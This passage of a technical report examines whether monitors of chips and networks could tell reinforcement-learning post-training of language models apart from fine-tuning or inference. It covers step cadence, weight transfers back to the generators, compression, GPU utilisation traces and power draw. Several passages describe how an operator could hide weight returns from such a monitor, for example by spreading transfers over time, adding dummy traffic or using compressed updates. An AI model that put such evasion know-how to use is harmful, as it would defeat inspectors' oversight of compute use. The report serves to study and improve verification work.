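With drained updates, each generator still goes through a form of batch drain, but the generators don't have to drain at the same time. PipelineRL comes closest to a constant load because the generator starts a new answer whenever one ends, which keeps the number in progress the same.

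In all three cases, generation and training both run continuously, so each needs its own chips instead of alternating on shared ones. Miles will not start a fully asynchronous run on shared chips. A generator chip decodes for the whole run, as it would in a busy chatbot service, and a training chip does the same work as in SFT. A monitor that judges each chip separately could correctly label one pool as inference and the other as training and still miss the RL run.

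The split of chips between the generation and training pools varies, so it doesn't identify an RL run either. Piché and colleagues used 48 GPUs for generation and 80 for training. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, used 192 for generation and 64 for training in one test run, and 128 for each in another.

Some traces of the loop remain, such as the generators' pauses for new weights. RadixArk tested Miles in fully asynchronous mode with a 744-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, and the median step took 263 seconds. With the default of one update per step, the generators would pause at about 0.004 Hz. Chips in the training pool also spend time waiting, which Chen and colleagues put at between 30% and 74% of the time in their runs. SFT should involve little such waiting, but RL operators can reduce the waiting in their own runs by moving chips from training to generation.

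### Chips that change roles or combine them

*DynaResize* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) moves chips between the training and generation pools during a run. In one test, it trained an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, starting with six for training and two for generation. After ten steps, it moved two GPUs from training to generation, and the average step then took 23.9 seconds instead of 39.8. The change held up the run for 187 seconds, compared with 255 for a simpler method.

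Changes this slow can't happen often, so DynaResize waits more than ten steps between them, which is at least four minutes at the faster rate. A chip that changes role would show a long stretch of training, a pause of several minutes and a long stretch of decode. The same pattern appears when an operator assigns a machine to a different job. If the chip later moves back to training, the sequence looks much like generate-then-fine-tune. The evidence for DynaResize is thin, however, because Du and colleagues tested it on a single server and chose a mixture of prompts that would make the two phases unequal.

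PivotRL, which Zhao and colleagues built, switches chips between roles much faster. It keeps copies of all the models in the host computers' memory, so any chip can load what it needs within seconds. As fewer answers remain to be generated, chips move to scoring, and when training ends they can return to generation or scoring. On 128 GPUs, PivotRL was 1.81 to 2.05 times as fast as a colocated system and 1.50 to 1.95 times as fast as a disaggregated one.

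In PivotRL, individual chips again change roles, but at irregular times that differ from chip to chip. A detector that looks for changes at a fixed interval could miss them. Counting how many chips are generating, scoring and training at each moment might work better, because that mix should still change in step with the batches. None of these design studies tests such a detector.

Rollplex is different because one chip does some training work while it generates. The forward pass in training covers both the prompt and the answer. The prompt is available from the start, so Rollplex processes it during decode, for both the model being trained and the reference model. The backward pass, the optimizer update and the answer's part of the forward pass still wait until generation is finished.

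Decode would look less distinctive to a monitor because dense computation runs alongside it. The cycle would remain, since Rollplex is synchronous and changes the weights only once per step. Rollplex also helps little with most text tasks, because the time it saves can't exceed the time that the prompt work would have taken on its own. Prompts typically made up 79–98% of the tokens in the four video tasks that Lu and colleagues studied, compared with 11–19% in two collections of mathematics problems.

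### Which layout developers use

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the most detailed account of a large run in 2026, describes an asynchronous, disaggregated system used to train a model with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active per token. Production jobs used up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for generation. Generators load new weights at different times, often mid-reply, and the system sets no hard limit on policy age. When the policy changes during a reply, the generator keeps its old KV cache until the reply ends, then recomputes the earlier text at the next turn. The system therefore combines steady decode, as in PipelineRL, with later bursts of prefill.

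Other developers have made similar choices. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate pools with in-flight updates, used for all of the model's multi-domain RL. The LongCat team at the Chinese company Meituan developed DORA. Chen and colleagues call PipelineRL the de facto implementation in open-source RL training.

The colocated layout is still in use. Chen and colleagues complain that slime, a widely used open-source framework, focuses on it and documents the asynchronous modes poorly. Lu and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still describe production systems as running the phases in sequence. This partly conflicts with the accounts of asynchronous runs, although Lu and colleagues are referring to systems that train only on answers from the current policy. Plausibly, the largest runs have moved towards asynchronous designs while many smaller ones still alternate between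 generation and training, but none of these sources counts runs by layout.

Design papers are good evidence of what is possible, and their speed comparisons show which designs operators have an incentive to adopt, though the comparisons deserve some caution. For example, Piché and colleagues report that PipelineRL learned about twice as fast as conventional RL on 128 GPUs, but they partly estimated the conventional system's speed from smaller tests.

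The papers are much weaker evidence of how common each layout is. Engineers publish when they have built something new, and a team that runs verl with colocated models has little to report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose runs may matter most to an inspector, are also missing from these accounts. A detector may need to account for the asynchronous layout however common it is, because the layout works at full scale. Reflection AI's RL campaign used about 10,500 GPUs over four weeks, and a detector that looked for chips alternating between decode and training would probably have missed it.

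## Returning new weights to the generator

Returning new weights to the generator is the signature that most directly distinguishes RL from generate-then-fine-tune, whichever layout the operator chooses. Whether a monitor could detect it depends on how much data moves, which links carry it, and what other traffic those links carry.

### Resharding

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the software cuts it into pieces called shards. Training keeps a gradient and optimizer state for every weight, so it spreads each copy of the model over many chips. Generation works better with fewer chips per copy, because chips that share a layer must exchange results for every new token. In Rollplex, Lu and colleagues split each layer of a 32-billion-parameter model across eight chips for training and four for generation. The training state would not fit in memory on four chips, and generation took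 up to 1.31 times as long on eight as on four.

Converting the weights from one layout to the other is called resharding. It involves more than cutting the model in different places. Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *WeightBridge*, explain that training and generation software may also store the same matrix in a different order, shape or number format. A typical update has four parts:

1. Gather. In an operation called AllGather, the training chips exchange shards until each has a complete layer.
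2. Convert. The software renames and rearranges the weights to suit the generator. It may also lower their precision. Chen and colleagues call it common to train in BF16 and generate in FP8, which stores each number in one byte instead of two.
3. Send. In a Broadcast, one chip sends the same data to every generator. In a point-to-point transfer, each training chip sends its part directly to the chips that need it.
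4. Load. Each generator chip keeps the parts it needs and overwrites the old weights.

AllGather and Broadcast are collective operations, in which a whole group of chips takes part. Most systems run them through NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. Inside a server, the data usually travels over NVLink, which connects GPUs directly. Between servers, it travels over InfiniBand or Ethernet. PCIe connects each GPU to the host computer, so weights that pass through host memory cross it too. Many systems also use RDMA, which lets a network card write into another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor.

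The system in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) sends about 260 GB of BF16 weights to six generation engines after every step. It handles one layer of about 4.8 GiB at a time, because neither side has room for a second full copy. The network between servers carries about 390 GB per second, so the transfer to each server takes only 0.7 seconds. Generation pauses during the update, and most of that time is spent gathering, converting and loading the weights.

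### Volume and transfer time

A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB at two bytes per parameter. Deploying it once after fine-tuning moves 60 GB, while an RL run that sends a copy to a single generator at every step moves 60 TB over 1,000 steps.

The total alone does not identify RL, because an operator who deploys a fine-tuned model to 1,000 generators also moves 60 TB. RL differs by sending new weights to the same generator repeatedly.

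Jiang, Hsia and colleagues give a formula for the shortest possible transfer time:

T = max(M / B, Mᵥ / Bᵥ)

M is the model's size and B is the combined outgoing bandwidth of the training servers. Mᵥ is the amount of data that generation server v needs, and Bᵥ is its incoming bandwidth. The slowest generation server determines the second term.

In one test, two training servers sent weights to two generation servers, and all four servers had 400 GB per second of bandwidth each. The model had 30.5 billion parameters and took up 61.1 GB, and each generation server needed a full copy. Together, the training servers could send one copy in 0.08 seconds, but each generation server needed 0.15 seconds to receive its copy, so the minimum transfer time was 0.15 seconds.

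The table applies the same reasoning to a 60 GB copy and one receiving server. It assumes a 260-second step, roughly what Chen and colleagues' results imply for a 235-billion-parameter model with 512 answers per step at 1.95 answers per second. The InfiniBand speed comes from a cluster described in *Nereus* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

| Connection | Speed | Time for 60 GB | Share of a 260-second step |
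|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 32 fast network cards | 400 GB/s | 0.15 s | 0.06% |
| One InfiniBand link | 25 GB/s | 2.4 s | 0.9% |
| 10 Gbit/s connection | 1.25 GB/s | 48 s | 18% |
| 1 Gbit/s connection | 0.125 GB/s | 480 s | Longer than the step |

On a fast cluster, the transfer is too short for a monitor to find by checking a chip's activity occasionally. But a network counter adds up all the bytes that pass, so even if the operator reads it once a minute, the extra 60 GB will appear in that minute's total.

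### Measured synchronisation times

Published times for updating the weights of very large models range from about one second to most of a minute. Moonshot AI's *checkpoint engine* takes about 20 seconds to update Kimi K2, a model with one trillion parameters, across thousands of GPUs. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports about two seconds for several terabytes of weights. Each GPU in that system sends only its own shards, directly to other GPUs.

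*fabric-lib* (2025) breaks down a 1.2-second weight update of Kimi K2 from 256 training GPUs to 128 generation GPUs. On one training GPU, gathering complete weights took 518 milliseconds and waiting for other GPUs took 357 milliseconds. Almost all of the network transfer ran in parallel with this work, so it added at most 42 milliseconds.

One test used the same model for WeightBridge and Miles, the production RL system mentioned earlier. Jiang, Hsia and colleagues report the results as ratios, which the formula above converts into approximate times.

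| System | What it updates | GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| checkpoint engine | Kimi K2 | Thousands | About 20 s |
| LlamaRL | Several terabytes of weights | Up to thousands | About 2 s |
| fabric-lib | Kimi K2, sent in FP8 | 256 training, 128 generation | 1.2 s |
| WeightBridge | Kimi K2, sent in BF16 | 256 training, 256 generation | About 2.7 s |
| Miles, default broadcast | Kimi K2, sent in BF16 | 256 training, 256 generation | About 43 s |

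These times come from different clusters, and most are developers' own measurements of software they want others to use. They show what an operator can achieve, but less carefully built systems can be much slower. In one production workload, Jiang, Hsia and colleagues observed GPUs stalling on weight transfer for up to 27% of the run time. Stalls that long should show up in utilisation readings, but operators have a strong reason to eliminate them.

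However, Jiang, Hsia and colleagues expect two trends to make communication more of a bottleneck. Many new models use only a small part of their weights for each token, which increases the data to transfer relative to the computation. Chips are also gaining computing speed faster than networks are gaining bandwidth.

Some large weight transfers in an RL run change how the models are divided among chips, rather than return new weights to the generator. Nereus, a system built by Jiang, Shi and colleagues, makes such changes while the job is running, for example when answers grow longer and need more memory. It uses AllGather to rearrange the shards and Broadcast to copy them to additional chips. In a test on up to 32 GPUs, each change took between 6.5 and 16 seconds.

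Layout changes are rare. A run of 1,000 steps that grew to 1,024 GPUs had six of them, which together took 49.5 seconds out of more than 17 hours, or 0.079%. That figure doesn't include the weight return at every step. A monitor that looked only for large bursts of weight traffic could mistake a layout change for a return, but over the whole run the six irregular layout changes would be easy to distinguish from the 1,000 regular returns.

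### Sending only the changes

An operator doesn't have to send a full copy of the weights, because most of the values the generator uses are unchanged after one step. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, compared consecutive versions of five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that about 99% of the BF16 values were identical.

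The cause is rounding. Training software normally keeps a copy of each weight in FP32, a four-byte format, and rounds it to BF16 for computation. A change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight usually leaves the BF16 value the same. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. At a typical RL learning rate, one update changes a weight by about 0.000003, so crossing the threshold would take about 26 updates in the same direction. The FP32 copy accumulates these small updates until the BF16 value changes.

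The trainer can therefore send only the positions and new values of the weights that changed. The generator overwrites those entries and then has exactly the same BF16 weights as if it had received a full copy. Miahi and Belilovsky used this method to train two 7-billion-parameter models over the public internet. The average update was 108 MB, compared with 14 GB for a full copy.

Other papers report similar reductions. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports about 100 times less communication when sending the same kind of update through NCCL. In *AReaL-DTE*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced compressed updates of 2.5 to 2.9 GB for a 30-billion-parameter model, compared with about 44.5 GB for dense checkpoints.

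Over 1,000 steps, updates of 2.7 GB still add up to 2.7 TB, or 45 times the 60 GB needed to deploy the model once. But each update is now small enough to resemble an ordinary file transfer.

LoRA offers another way to send less, because training changes only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The adapter represents the change to each matrix as the product of two thin ones. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 16 has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 values, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. If every matrix in the 30-billion-parameter model had this shape, the adapter would take about 0.5 GB. The generator has to keep the adapter separate for this to work. If the trainer merges the adapter into the main weights first, it has to send those weights or their changes.

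The operator can also return weights less often. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98% of BF16 values were unchanged after eight steps. One update every eight steps would therefore contain less than 2% of the weights, about a quarter of the roughly 8% that eight separate updates would contain in total. Earlier results on policy age suggest that a delay of this length does little harm to training.

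In a colocated system, the weights may not need to move. Rollplex keeps one physical copy of most weights on each chip and lets the training and generation software read it in their own layouts. After an update, it copies and rearranges only the weights whose layouts are incompatible. The generator can use the rest of the new weights immediately.

### RL across distant sites

Sending a full copy of the weights over an ordinary internet connection is slow. Miahi and Belilovsky cite an RL run with a 32-billion-parameter model in which sending 62 GB to the generators took 14 minutes on average, or about 0.6 Gbit/s. A monitor on such a connection would easily find the transfer because it takes up a large part of the run.

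Compression reduces the bandwidth needed to send new weights to the generator. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 50 seconds of computation between updates, Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that keeping GPUs busy 90% of the time requires about 20 Gbit/s with full copies and about 0.2 Gbit/s with compressed updates. Peng and colleagues tested their method at 0.1 to 10 Gbit/s. At 1 Gbit/s, the transfer alone takes about 22 seconds for a 2.7 GB update and about six minutes for a 44.5 GB dense checkpoint.

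The coding company Cursor already uses this arrangement commercially, running RL across three or four clusters around the world, according to Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*. Fireworks AI, which provides the infrastructure, says that it reduces the size of each transfer by about 98% and that the clusters stay within minutes of each other. The vendor is describing its own product, but the reduction is in line with the research results.

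When a site only generates answers and training happens elsewhere, its chips look like those of an ordinary inference service. The same machines may also be serving customers, since Fireworks AI says it reuses production inference capacity for RL. The remaining evidence is a stream of small, regular downloads, but these cross a site boundary, where an inspector has fewer connections to monitor than inside a data centre and a second company may keep records.

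Generators don't have to download new weights directly from the training site. In Peng and colleagues' system, the trainer writes each update to shared storage, and the generators fetch it from there. Fine-tuning jobs also write checkpoints to storage, so to identify reinforcement learning, an inspector would have to establish that the machines generating text keep reading the new checkpoints.

Sending full copies of the weights through storage is slow. Laminar (Sheng et al.) reports that preparing a 4 GB shard for storage took about eight seconds, and transferring it over a standard network took another 10 to 20 seconds. This delay matters much less with compressed updates.

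### Network counters and training traffic

Network counters are the most promising place to look for weight return, but only on the links between the training machines and the generator, because training itself also moves a lot of data. Miahi and Belilovsky note that a 32-billion-parameter model has 128 GB of FP32 gradients, and that exchanging them among four training machines moves hundreds of gigabytes per round. One BF16 copy of the model's weights is about half the size of its gradients.

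Weight sharding adds more traffic because, in a common method, each chip stores only a slice of every layer and gathers the rest for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. If the 30-billion-parameter model processes its batch in eight portions, each training server may receive up to 8 × 2 × 60 = 960 GB per step, not counting gradients. Returning one 60 GB copy adds about 6%. It also uses AllGather, the same operation that collects the slices, so its traffic would look much like the rest.

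On a colocated system, then, ordinary training traffic would probably hide the return of weights. The return should be easier to detect with separate pools, because gradients stay within the training pool. The links into the generation pool carry prompts, new weights and whatever else the generators need. The two million tokens of text in the earlier worked example take up only about 8 MB at four bytes per token. Even the 108 MB update for a 7-billion-parameter model is more than ten times larger.

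The generation pool also carries heavy traffic unrelated to weight updates. *fabric-lib* describes transfers of KV caches from chips that run prefill to chips that run decode, and exchanges among chips that hold different parts of the same model. A counter on a generator's network card would count this traffic together with the new weights. Counters on the links between the training and generation pools would separate the two, but the inspector would need to know which machines train, which generate and how they are connected.

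The return of weights to the generator could be most visible when generation and training run on separate chips. An inspector who knew each machine's role could look for repeated transfers from the training pool to the generation pool, with finished answers going the other way. Some other workloads also send out weights repeatedly, such as an SFT run that evaluates every checkpoint on separate chips.

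An operator could also try to hide the flow by spreading it over time. Over a 260-second step, 60 GB averages 0.23 GB per second, less than 0.1% of the capacity of a 400 GB/s server. WeightBridge already has an asynchronous mode that stages the new weights in host memory while training and generation continue. This removes the burst but doesn't reduce the total volume. Adding dummy traffic would make the volume harder to interpret, and would need little extra bandwidth if the updates were already compressed. Judging by the transfer sizes, these methods would probably work, but none of these systems was tested against a monitor.

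### Signs on the generator chip

On-chip counters could record the side effects of a weight update, such as a pause in decode or a burst of prefill. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that, like AReaL, clears the generators' KV caches when new weights arrive. Compressing the update would not remove the burst of prefill that follows, because the burst depends on the arrival of new weights, not on the size of the message.

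The software on the generator may have no record of the transfer. With the one-sided writes that *fabric-lib* describes, the training machines place new weights directly in the generators' memory without notifying the generation nodes. The network card would still have received the data, but the lack of a recorded transfer in the inference software's logs would be weak evidence that no update took place.

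The most direct evidence would come from the generator's memory, because weights don't change during ordinary inference. *Concordia* (2026), a failure-recovery system, checks which small blocks of GPU memory have changed since the last backup. In a test on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the first check found 20 MB of changes, all from the KV cache. Later checks found none, which the paper attributes to the fixed weights. Each check took 18.9 milliseconds, less than 4% of the time needed to answer a prompt.

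A similar check might detect even compressed RL updates. Concordia's figures imply 4 KB blocks, each holding 2,048 BF16 weights. If 1% of the weights change, spread evenly, each block contains about 20 changed weights, so nearly every block would register as changed. Updates to a separate LoRA adapter would be harder to detect because the adapter is small and the main weights stay fixed.

Concordia was not designed for inspections, and its software runs on the operator's own machine. Heim and colleagues judged that monitors cannot currently collect evidence of weight changes, and their judgement therefore still applies when the operator is untrusted. A trustworthy version would need to report that the weights had changed without revealing them, and confirm that the same chip was generating text before and after the change.

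## What production RL runs show

The patterns described so far come mainly from algorithms and system designs. They can be checked against logs from actual RL runs, which record how long each phase took and, in a few cases, how busy each GPU was.

The published runs are not a representative sample. Most come from Chinese companies and laboratories, including ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and most are colocated and synchronous. Many of the papers also introduce software that reduces idle time, which gave the researchers a reason to start with runs that had a lot of idle time.

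### Step times and answer lengths

*RL in the Wild* (Zhou et al.) has less of this bias because its main purpose is to describe workloads. It draws on logs from the development of two 235-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. One was trained in image understanding on 256 GPUs and the other in mathematics and tool use on 128, both in colocated set-ups. For timing, memory and scaling, the study relies mostly on four smaller open tasks, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

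The long steps that set RL apart from serving and pre-training also occur with small models. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 80 synchronous steps on 16 H800 GPUs took 52 hours and 14 minutes, or about 39 minutes per step. Allowing a policy age of up to 8 reduced the time per step to about 25 minutes.

*Taming the Long-Tail* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure for a larger model. It analyses a ByteDance log in which a 32-billion-parameter model took 11 days to complete 385 steps on 128 H20 GPUs, or about 40 minutes per step. The developers also spent about 20 minutes evaluating the model every five steps. Evaluation is inference, so this run would have a second, slower cycle, repeating every three to four hours.

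Steps take this long mainly because some answers are very long. In the mathematics task that Zhou and colleagues studied, the median answer had 8,388 tokens and the longest about 32,000. In the image task, the median was 2,979 tokens and the longest was again about 32,000, so the longest answer needed almost eleven times as many decode passes as the median one. In tool use, by contrast, nine in ten outputs had 513 tokens or fewer, although the longest exceeded 4,000.

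Answer lengths can also change during a run, which changes the cadence. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *History Rhymes*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and saw the average answer grow from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 steps. Zhou and colleagues found much weaker trends in their 235-billion-parameter models, and a small model's answers got shorter in a search task. A detector tuned to a fixed cadence could therefore stop detecting a run as it progresses.

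### Generation's share of a step

In most published runs, generation takes well over half the time of each step. He et al. limited answers to 16,000 tokens and found that generation took 91% of step time for a mathematics model and 84% for a code model. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, the share exceeded 95%.

In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the same 16,000-token limit to train 14-billion-parameter models on 32 H800 GPUs. In one of their three tasks, a separate language model judged the answers. *Seer*, by Qin, He and colleagues (2025), reports on three production workloads, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. A dash in the table means the paper gives no separate figure.

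| Source | Workload | Generation | Scoring | Training | Weight return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Mathematics | 91% | – | – | – |
| He and colleagues | Code | 84% | – | – | – |
| Gao and colleagues | Mathematics | 72% | 5% | 23% | – |
| Gao and colleagues | Code | 66% | 13% | 21% | – |
| Gao and colleagues | Model as judge | 71% | 7% | 22% | – |
| Qin and colleagues | Kimi K2 | 87% | – | 10% | 3% |
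| Qin and colleagues | Moonlight | 84% | – | 14% | 2% |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63% | – | 31% | 6% |

Some runs fall outside this range. In the video task that Zhou and colleagues profiled, the model read long inputs and wrote about 167 tokens on average, and generation sometimes took only 30–40% of the time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a synchronous GRPO run with prompt and answer lengths copied from a Microsoft Azure serving log. Generation took 49% of the average step, and 58% after the experimenters lengthened the answers.

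The share also changes when only generation gets faster or slower. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) compares several methods for choosing which answers to generate, using a 14-billion-parameter model on 64 H200s. Because every method trained on the same number of answers, the policy update took about 104 to 115 seconds, while generation time varied. A monitor might therefore detect training bursts of similar length separated by very different intervals.

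### Chips that run out of work

Three of the papers include traces of streaming multiprocessor (SM) utilisation, which measures how busy a GPU's processing units are. All three traces show batch drain.

In Gao and colleagues' trace, GPU utilisation peaks near 80% at the start of generation. As the short answers finish, one GPU after another drops to zero and stays idle until the batch is complete. Zhou and colleagues' trace, from a 32-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, shows one GPU at zero late in generation while another is still working. They also note that the GPU often pauses briefly during decode while it waits for the host processor to schedule more work.

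He and colleagues recorded an RL run of a 32-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs. The first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase. If generation takes 91% of a 20-minute step, that GPU generates for a little over four minutes and is idle for almost 14, with less than two minutes left for scoring and training. The GPU with the longest answer decodes for the full 18 minutes. A monitor that samples only one GPU could therefore record very different activity depending on which GPU it samples.

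Absolute utilisation is a poor guide to whether a system is running RL post-training. Gao and colleagues reported a peak of 80%, while Lu and colleagues reported less than 19% for decode on the same type of chip. Different batches or definitions of utilisation may explain the gap, but either way, a threshold learned from one system may fail on another. The change over time, from busy to idle and then to training, should carry over better between systems.

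Estimates of the total idle time also vary. He and colleagues estimate it at more than 46% of GPU resources with verl, close to the half that Cheng and colleagues found. *TIDE* (2026) reports a lower total loss of 17–40% per step, which includes GPUs that were still decoding but had too few answers left to work efficiently. Completely idle GPUs wasted up to 30% of GPU-hours.

In Qin and colleagues' run with Qwen2-VL-72B, the tail took up nearly half of the generation phase. Answers to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths, so a server that generates a whole group of long ones finishes much later than the other servers.

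Earlier in the same phase, growing KV caches filled the GPUs' memory, and the software evicted the caches of some unfinished answers and later had to recompute them. This recomputation is prefill, like the burst that follows a weight update in systems such as AReaL, so a burst of prefill during decode is weaker evidence of new weights than it first appears.

A limit on answer length can make the tail end abruptly. In one test in *CTRL* (2026), a model in "thinking" mode produced a median answer of 8,519 tokens, and 19.1% of answers reached the 16,000-token limit. Answers that start together and reach the limit should stop at about the same time, so the load would fall part of the way and then drop suddenly. In Gao and colleagues' tasks, three quarters of the answers had no more than about 1,100 tokens while the longest reached 16,000, which leaves a long period with very little work.

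### The training burst

Training starts once the last answer is finished and scored. It is more uniform than generation in that all the GPUs take part, but its speed can vary widely. In the 235-billion-parameter image run, Zhou and colleagues measured between 0.8 and 341 tokens per GPU per second for single portions of a batch.

Answer length again explains much of the range in throughput. The slowest portion had sequences of 435 tokens and the fastest had sequences of 31,280. The software split every sequence across four GPUs, so with short sequences the GPUs spent much of their time exchanging data. Utilisation might not fall as far as throughput, because the communication routines also run on the GPU, but it is unlikely to stay constant during the burst.

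Memory use during training is uneven too. Zhou and colleagues recorded memory use on a coding task and found spikes where long sequences required many intermediate values. They had already moved the optimizer state to host memory to avoid running out of space. SFT on equally long texts would probably produce similar spikes, so they don't help much in identifying a run as RL.

More GPUs do not necessarily shorten the burst. In the mathematics task, the training phase took 301 seconds on 32 GPUs and 449 seconds on 128, because communication became the bottleneck. Zhou and colleagues kept their production runs fairly small because RL scaled poorly. Reflection AI's asynchronous run on about 10,500 GPUs suggests that this limit depends heavily on the system, so these traces may not be representative of the largest runs.

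### Agents that wait for their surroundings

When RL trains an agent, the model acts in an environment such as a web browser and waits for the result before acting again. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained two models to operate computers. The 35-billion-parameter model used 192 H200s, and the 397-billion-parameter model used 512. Half of the GPUs generated rollouts and half trained the model, with a policy age of at most four steps. Up to 2,000 virtual machines ran the software that the agents operated.

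Each run took about five days for 1,000 steps, or roughly seven minutes per step. Wang and colleagues write that rollouts dominated the cost and that the trainer was "comparatively idle while waiting for episode completions". They also write that rollout latency was not the bottleneck, which is hard to reconcile with the trainer having to wait, and they give no utilisation trace that could resolve this. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports the same division of 512 GPUs and the same run time. Both papers come from work on Alibaba's Qwen models, so they are probably not independent observations.

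Other accounts make it plausible that training GPUs sit idle while they wait for answers. *SeamlessFlow* (2025) describes training pools in agent RL as chronically short of data when developers require answers to come from a policy close to the current one. In *Let It Flow* (2025), training uses GPUs in short bursts, so the system moves some GPUs from generation to training once enough answers are ready, then moves them back. An inspector watching a training pool might therefore see short bursts of activity separated by long gaps, even while the generation pool is busy.

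Slow rollouts can leave a GPU idle in the middle of generation as well as at the end. *Part II* (2025), a paper on the ROLL Flash system, reports that most agent rollouts finish within seconds but some take minutes because an environment starts slowly or the network is slow. *Heddle* (2026) reports that the slowest rollout took more than four times as long as the median.

Better scheduling removes much of this idle time. In *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), GPUs sat idle when the system counted rollouts waiting for a tool towards its limit on active rollouts. Limiting waiting and active rollouts separately raised generation from 147 to 410 tokens per second. A fully asynchronous step took 572 seconds, about half as long as a colocated one. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that GPUs sat idle for 5 to 10 minutes before each step while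 environments reset. The system now prepares the next environments while the model trains.

Agents can also become faster as they learn. Wang and colleagues' model began to combine several actions in one turn, which shortened its rollouts by 33–45% while task performance stayed the same. The cadence of such a run would speed up, whereas a mathematics run would slow down as its answers grew longer.

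### How developers fill the tail

Many of these traces show a baseline, and the same papers describe improvements to it. Qin and colleagues shortened the tail, the time spent on the last answers, by 72–94% while keeping the run synchronous. A monitor would still detect alternating phases, but with a much shorter tail.

RollPacker, a system by Gao and colleagues, postpones prompts with long answers and groups them into a separate step. In their coding example, four short steps came before each long one, and the five together took about a third less time than in the baseline. This replaced the baseline's regular cycle with an uneven pattern. During the long steps, RollPacker also starts computing gradients on GPUs that have no answers left to generate, but it waits for the full batch before updating the weights.

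Hu and colleagues use idle GPUs to train the small draft model for speculative decoding, so backward passes for that model appear before the policy has finished generating. *CTRL* runs training and generation on the same GPUs at the same time, which would make it difficult for a monitor to separate the two phases.

### Comparison with serving and batch generation

Zhou and colleagues left arrival times out of their published workload data because all the prompts in a synchronous RL step are available at once. Requests to a chatbot service arrive over time, and new ones replace those that finish, so the load follows demand and doesn't necessarily drain at regular intervals.

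Prompt and answer lengths are less useful for telling RL from serving. Zhou and colleagues describe serving as having long inputs and short outputs, and their tool-use and video RL tasks had the same pattern. Outputs in their image task were often long, but the GRPO run with Azure's lengths shows that RL can match a serving workload's lengths exactly. *ROSE* (2026) even runs rollouts on GPUs that also serve users.

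A one-off batch generation job is closer to RL because it also starts with a fixed set of prompts and has to wait for its slowest answers, but it does so only once. The earlier example of 900 RL steps with 512 answers each produces 460,800 answers and 900 tails, one per step. A batch job could generate the same number of answers from one long queue, starting a new prompt whenever an answer finishes, and would have a single tail after the prompts run out.

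| | Synchronous colocated RL | Chatbot service | One-off batch generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of load | A whole batch at once | Requests arrive over time | A whole dataset at once |
| End of load | A tail at every step | Depends on demand | One tail at the end |
| What follows | Training, then a new batch | More requests | Possibly one fine-tuning run |

An operator could also divide the batch job into 900 parts and let each one finish before starting the next. This would reproduce the tails, but without training bursts between them. Repeated tails are therefore informative only when training follows each one, and even then they do not prove that the new weights reached the generator.

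None of these papers compares RL with SFT on the same model, data and chips, but *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives totals for both stages of one model's development on H200 clusters. SFT took about 17,205 GPU-hours, and a 40-step RL run took 763, or about 19 per step. The stages used different amounts of data, so the totals are not evidence of how their activity patterns differ. They show only that an RL run can be a small part of a developer's total computation and easy to overlook in monthly totals.

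Wang and colleagues did something close to generate-then-fine-tune before RL. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt the training tasks, kept 3,578 successful attempts, and fine-tuned their own models on them for one pass. At 512 examples per batch, that is about seven updates, though there may have been more because the software split long attempts into several examples. The RL run that followed had 1,000 updates. Fine-tuning used 512 GPUs, as many as the larger RL run, so a recording of both stages would have come close to the missing comparison. However, the paper does not report how long fine-tuning took or its utilisation.

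## Power measured phase by phase

Production logs show how long each phase of an RL step lasts but seldom record how much power the chips draw. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) at NVIDIA measured this under controlled conditions in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, while looking for ways to save electricity. They ran GRPO on H100 chips and the newer GB200 in colocated, disaggregated synchronous and asynchronous layouts. Their software, EE-RL, samples every GPU's energy counter every 200 milliseconds. The measurements include GPUs that are waiting but exclude CPUs, the network and cooling.

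### Clock speed and power

A GPU's built-in power management, which the paper calls the governor, keeps the clock near its maximum (about 1,980 MHz on an H100) in every phase. A lower clock reduces power because the chip switches less often and can run at a lower voltage. It saves energy only if the work doesn't take much longer, since energy is power multiplied by time.

Sharma and colleagues compared the governor with fixed clocks of 1,650 MHz for generation and 1,350 MHz for training, using the model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 32 H100s. The fixed clocks reduced power in every phase and had little effect on how long each phase took. Power fell most in the log-probability pass and in training, which both ran at 1,350 MHz. Repeated colocated runs at these settings used 10% to 16% less energy per training token and were 2% to 4% slower, depending on the batch size. A monitor can't assign a fixed wattage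 to decode or to a backward pass, because the wattage also depends on the clock, which the operator can change.

The clock tests also give indirect evidence of how the energy divides between phases. In colocated runs of Nemotron-Super-49B on 64 H100s, lowering only the training clock to 1,200 MHz saved 5% to 8% of the energy, while lowering both the training and generation clocks to that speed saved 21% to 23%. Generation therefore probably used most of the energy, although the phases may respond differently to the same clock.

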